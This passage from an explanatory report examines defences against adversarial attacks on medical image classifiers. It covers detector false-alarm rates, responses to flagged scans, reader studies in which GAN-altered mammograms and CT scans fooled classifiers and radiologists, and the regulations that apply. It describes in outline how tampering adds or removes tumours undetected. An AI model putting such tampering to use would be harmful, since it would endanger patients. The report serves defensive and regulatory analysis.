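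A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska advise users to set it according to whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more. Under a normal distribution, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would require a threshold of about 3.9 standard deviations instead of their usual two. Any attacked image whose prediction moved by less than that would go undetected.

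It would also be hard to show that a detector had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A hospital would have to run it on 30,000 clean scans with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. The chest X-ray test set had 624 images, so one false alarm would be a rate of 0.16%.

The problem is worse for CT if the detector judges each slice separately. At a false-positive rate of 3.0% per slice, a clean scan of 300 slices would have nine flagged slices on average. If the errors were independent, almost every clean scan would have at least one flagged slice, and even at 0.01% per slice, about 3% of clean scans would.

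False alarms can also come in batches. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a method for spotting attacked images by how several deepfake detectors responded to them. Resaving ordinary images as JPEGs produced nearly the same pattern of responses as an attack, with a similarity above 0.92, where 1 is identical. The test used only twenty images, none of them medical. But if a medical detector had the same weakness, a clinic that changed its compression settings could set off an alarm on every scan it sent.

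### What to do with a flagged scan

A hospital can fetch the original image from the scanner, have a doctor read the scan without the software, or scan the patient again. Researchers have published very little about how long these options take, so most of the delays below are rough estimates.

Fetching the original should take seconds or minutes if the scanner still holds a copy. A computer can hash the pixels of both files and compare the results. If they match, nobody altered the scan on its way to the classifier, and the classifier's answer can go to the doctor. If they differ, the classifier can read the scanner's copy instead. This would clear most false alarms without taking anybody's time, and it would show the hospital how often attacks happen. Lossy compression and anonymisation would interfere with this check, as they do with signatures.

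However, a hospital that can do this for flagged scans can do it for all of them, since hashing a file takes very little computation. It would then get most of the benefit of a digital signature and have little need for the detector. Like a signature, the comparison does not protect a skin-cancer app.

Reading without AI adds almost no delay where a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Where the software works alone, the patient must wait for a free doctor. In the tests of *CT-GAN* (2019), which Mirsky's group built to add or remove tumours in CT scans, radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. At that speed, 15 false alarms a day would take a radiologist two and a half hours. If the software moves urgent cases up the queue, a flagged patient should keep a high place until somebody has looked at the scan.

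Repeating the scan takes a few minutes if the patient is still in the room, but otherwise it means another appointment, perhaps days or weeks later. With X-rays and CT, it also means a second dose of radiation, which 30,000 patients in the example would receive unnecessarily. The repeat may not show whether the first scan was altered, because a detector that reacted to the patient's unusual anatomy will probably react again, and an intruder who is still in the network can alter the new scan too. So a repeat makes sense mainly when no trustworthy copy exists and the doctor can't rely on the image.

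### Would a radiologist notice?

Whether a doctor's reading protects the patient depends on what the attacker changed. An imperceptible perturbation leaves any tumour visible in the scan, so a radiologist who doesn't notice the attack can still make the right diagnosis. Visible tampering adds a tumour to the scan or removes one, so even a careful reading leads to the wrong diagnosis.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that imperceptible perturbations may be easy for an expert to catch, because the software's answer won't match what the image shows. They didn't test this. Their argument depends on the expert looking at the image with an open mind and not mistaking the software's wrong answer for a finding they missed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite attacks on skin images and lung CT that succeeded 99% of the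 time without radiologists detecting them.

Both main reader studies tested visible tampering. Zhou's group trained an image generator to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and to remove it from diseased ones. The altered images fooled a classifier in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right. Removing a cancer worked 95.5% of the time, and inserting one worked 65.5% of the time.

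Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. They next studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed, and then judged 440 new images. The table shows the share of real and fake images they identified correctly before and after this training.

| Reader and experience | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
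|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues think that better training could still help, and that a few more false alarms would be acceptable in return. The results give limited support for this. Only Reader 3 clearly improved overall. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also rejected more real images, and Reader 5 caught fewer fakes than before. More time didn't obviously help, since the two slowest readers were also the least accurate.

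The false alarms would matter more in a clinic than in a test where half the images were fake. Reader 4, the best at spotting fakes, failed to recognise 6% of real images as real, twice the false-positive rate of the noise test. In an earlier session, the readers judged 100 images without knowing that all were real, and three of the five recognised only 53% to 60% as real. The images had a lower resolution than ordinary mammograms, which may have made real ones look odd. The test also involved no diagnosis, and in a clinic the patient's history and earlier scans might reveal that a tumour was fake.

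The CT-GAN study was closer to ordinary work, because three radiologists first diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that any had been tampered with. These were 30 scans with added cancers, 30 with cancers removed, and 20 untouched scans, half of them with cancer. The study reports average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. Counted by patient, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed. One radiologist mentioned noise in one scan, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

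The researchers then explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. Adding cancer now succeeded 70% of the time, and removing it 90%. The warning therefore helped with added tumours, but the radiologists also suspected genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers. (They did much better against crude tampering. One of them identified all ten scans into which a program had simply pasted a tumour, but wrongly called three of ten genuine scans fake.)

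Both studies suggest that doctors can't be the main defence against convincing tampering, though neither study is large. Defences built into a classifier won't help much either. The lung-cancer classifier in the CT-GAN tests diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours, which was in a sense correct because each scan did show a tumour. Mirsky's group, and later Levy's, recommended digital signatures to detect such tampering.

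### Changing a model that is already in use

Adversarial training changes every weight in the classifier. The old test results therefore don't apply to the retrained model, and the manufacturer has to test it on patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence the agency would like for a medical device that uses AI. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA suggests that three or more hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Manufacturers should decide in advance what counts as success and report results separately by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment.

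Testing whether a retrained classifier still detects a rare disease takes many scans. To check that it still finds 90% of pneumonias, to within three percentage points at the usual 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 384 patients with pneumonia. In the X-rays that Han's group used, 2.4% showed pneumonia, so finding that many cases would take some 16,000 consecutive X-rays. Selecting known cases from an archive would reduce the number. The manufacturer can't skip the test, because adversarial training did the most harm to the diagnosis of rare diseases in that same study.

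An external detector does not change the classifier, so every scan that passes gets the same diagnosis as before, but the system now withholds a diagnosis for each scan the detector rejects. If the detector rejects sick patients more often than healthy ones, as Watson and Al Moubayed's results suggest it might, the software will find fewer sick patients on its own. The hospital therefore needs to know the detector's false-positive rate for each disease and each scanner, as well as the overall rate.

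Somebody also has to reset the detector's threshold whenever the manufacturer updates the classifier. The ACR and SIIM already advise practices to monitor their imaging software, which could include counting the detector's alarms. At 500 scans a day, a detector with a 3.0% false-positive rate should raise 15 alarms, give or take four. If it raises 40 in a day, a scanner or a compression setting has probably changed.

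American manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains how to submit a plan for later updates along with the device. According to a summary on Mondaq, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the updates it covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one. A plan could presumably cover retraining against newly discovered attacks, with limits on how much clean accuracy the new version may lose. This would save paperwork, but the manufacturer would still have to do the testing.

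### What the rules require in December 2026

#### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

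Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a test attack or a minimum robust accuracy. Because it includes the words "where appropriate", a manufacturer whose product reads only signed scans from a hospital's own machines could reasonably claim to need less protection inside the model than the maker of a skin-cancer app. Technical standards should eventually settle some of this, but the law firm CMS lists delays to them among the reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

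Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the compliance dates for high-risk AI, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI embedded in medical devices must now comply from 2 August 2028, and stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027. Article 15 therefore doesn't yet bind the maker of a medical image classifier.

Classifiers already on the market by then may be exempt for longer, because the Act does not apply to existing high-risk systems until their makers significantly change the design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who benefits from this exemption. If retraining a classifier on attacked images counted as a significant change, it would bring an old product under the Act, which could discourage manufacturers from defending it.

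It is also uncertain whether Article 15 will apply to medical devices in its present form. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, described AI-enabled medical devices as confirmed high-risk, but pointed to a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for them.

#### The United States

The FDA covers the subject in two documents. The final guidance on security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA reissued it partly to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance is not binding, but US law imposes cybersecurity duties on the makers of many connected devices.

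The draft guidance on AI is more specific about evasion attacks. In the cybersecurity section, the FDA lists model evasion as a threat and suggests adversarial training, along with strict checks that incoming data "conforms to expected patterns". Manufacturers who use adversarial training should explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. They should also justify their security testing, which should at least include tests with malformed input (to see whether the software fails) and simulated break-ins.

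Asking about lost accuracy is sensible, since studies of adversarial training have often left it out. The other suggestions are weaker. An attacked X-ray has the right format, size and brightness range, so it would pass a simple check, and a more sensitive check would raise the false alarms described above. The required tests look for ordinary software faults and ways to break into the system, and a manufacturer could complete them without running PGD, let alone an attack adapted to the defence.

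This guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA's page for it is marked "Not for implementation". The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but has since moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

#### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language, and it imposes no duties on anyone. The March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026, with only small corrections.

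NIST's terms are useful to a hospital buying software because "robust against adversarial attacks" can mean many things. The contract could use them to require the manufacturer to report accuracy under a white-box evasion attack on the whole product, including any detector, at a stated perturbation budget. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft requires that figure.
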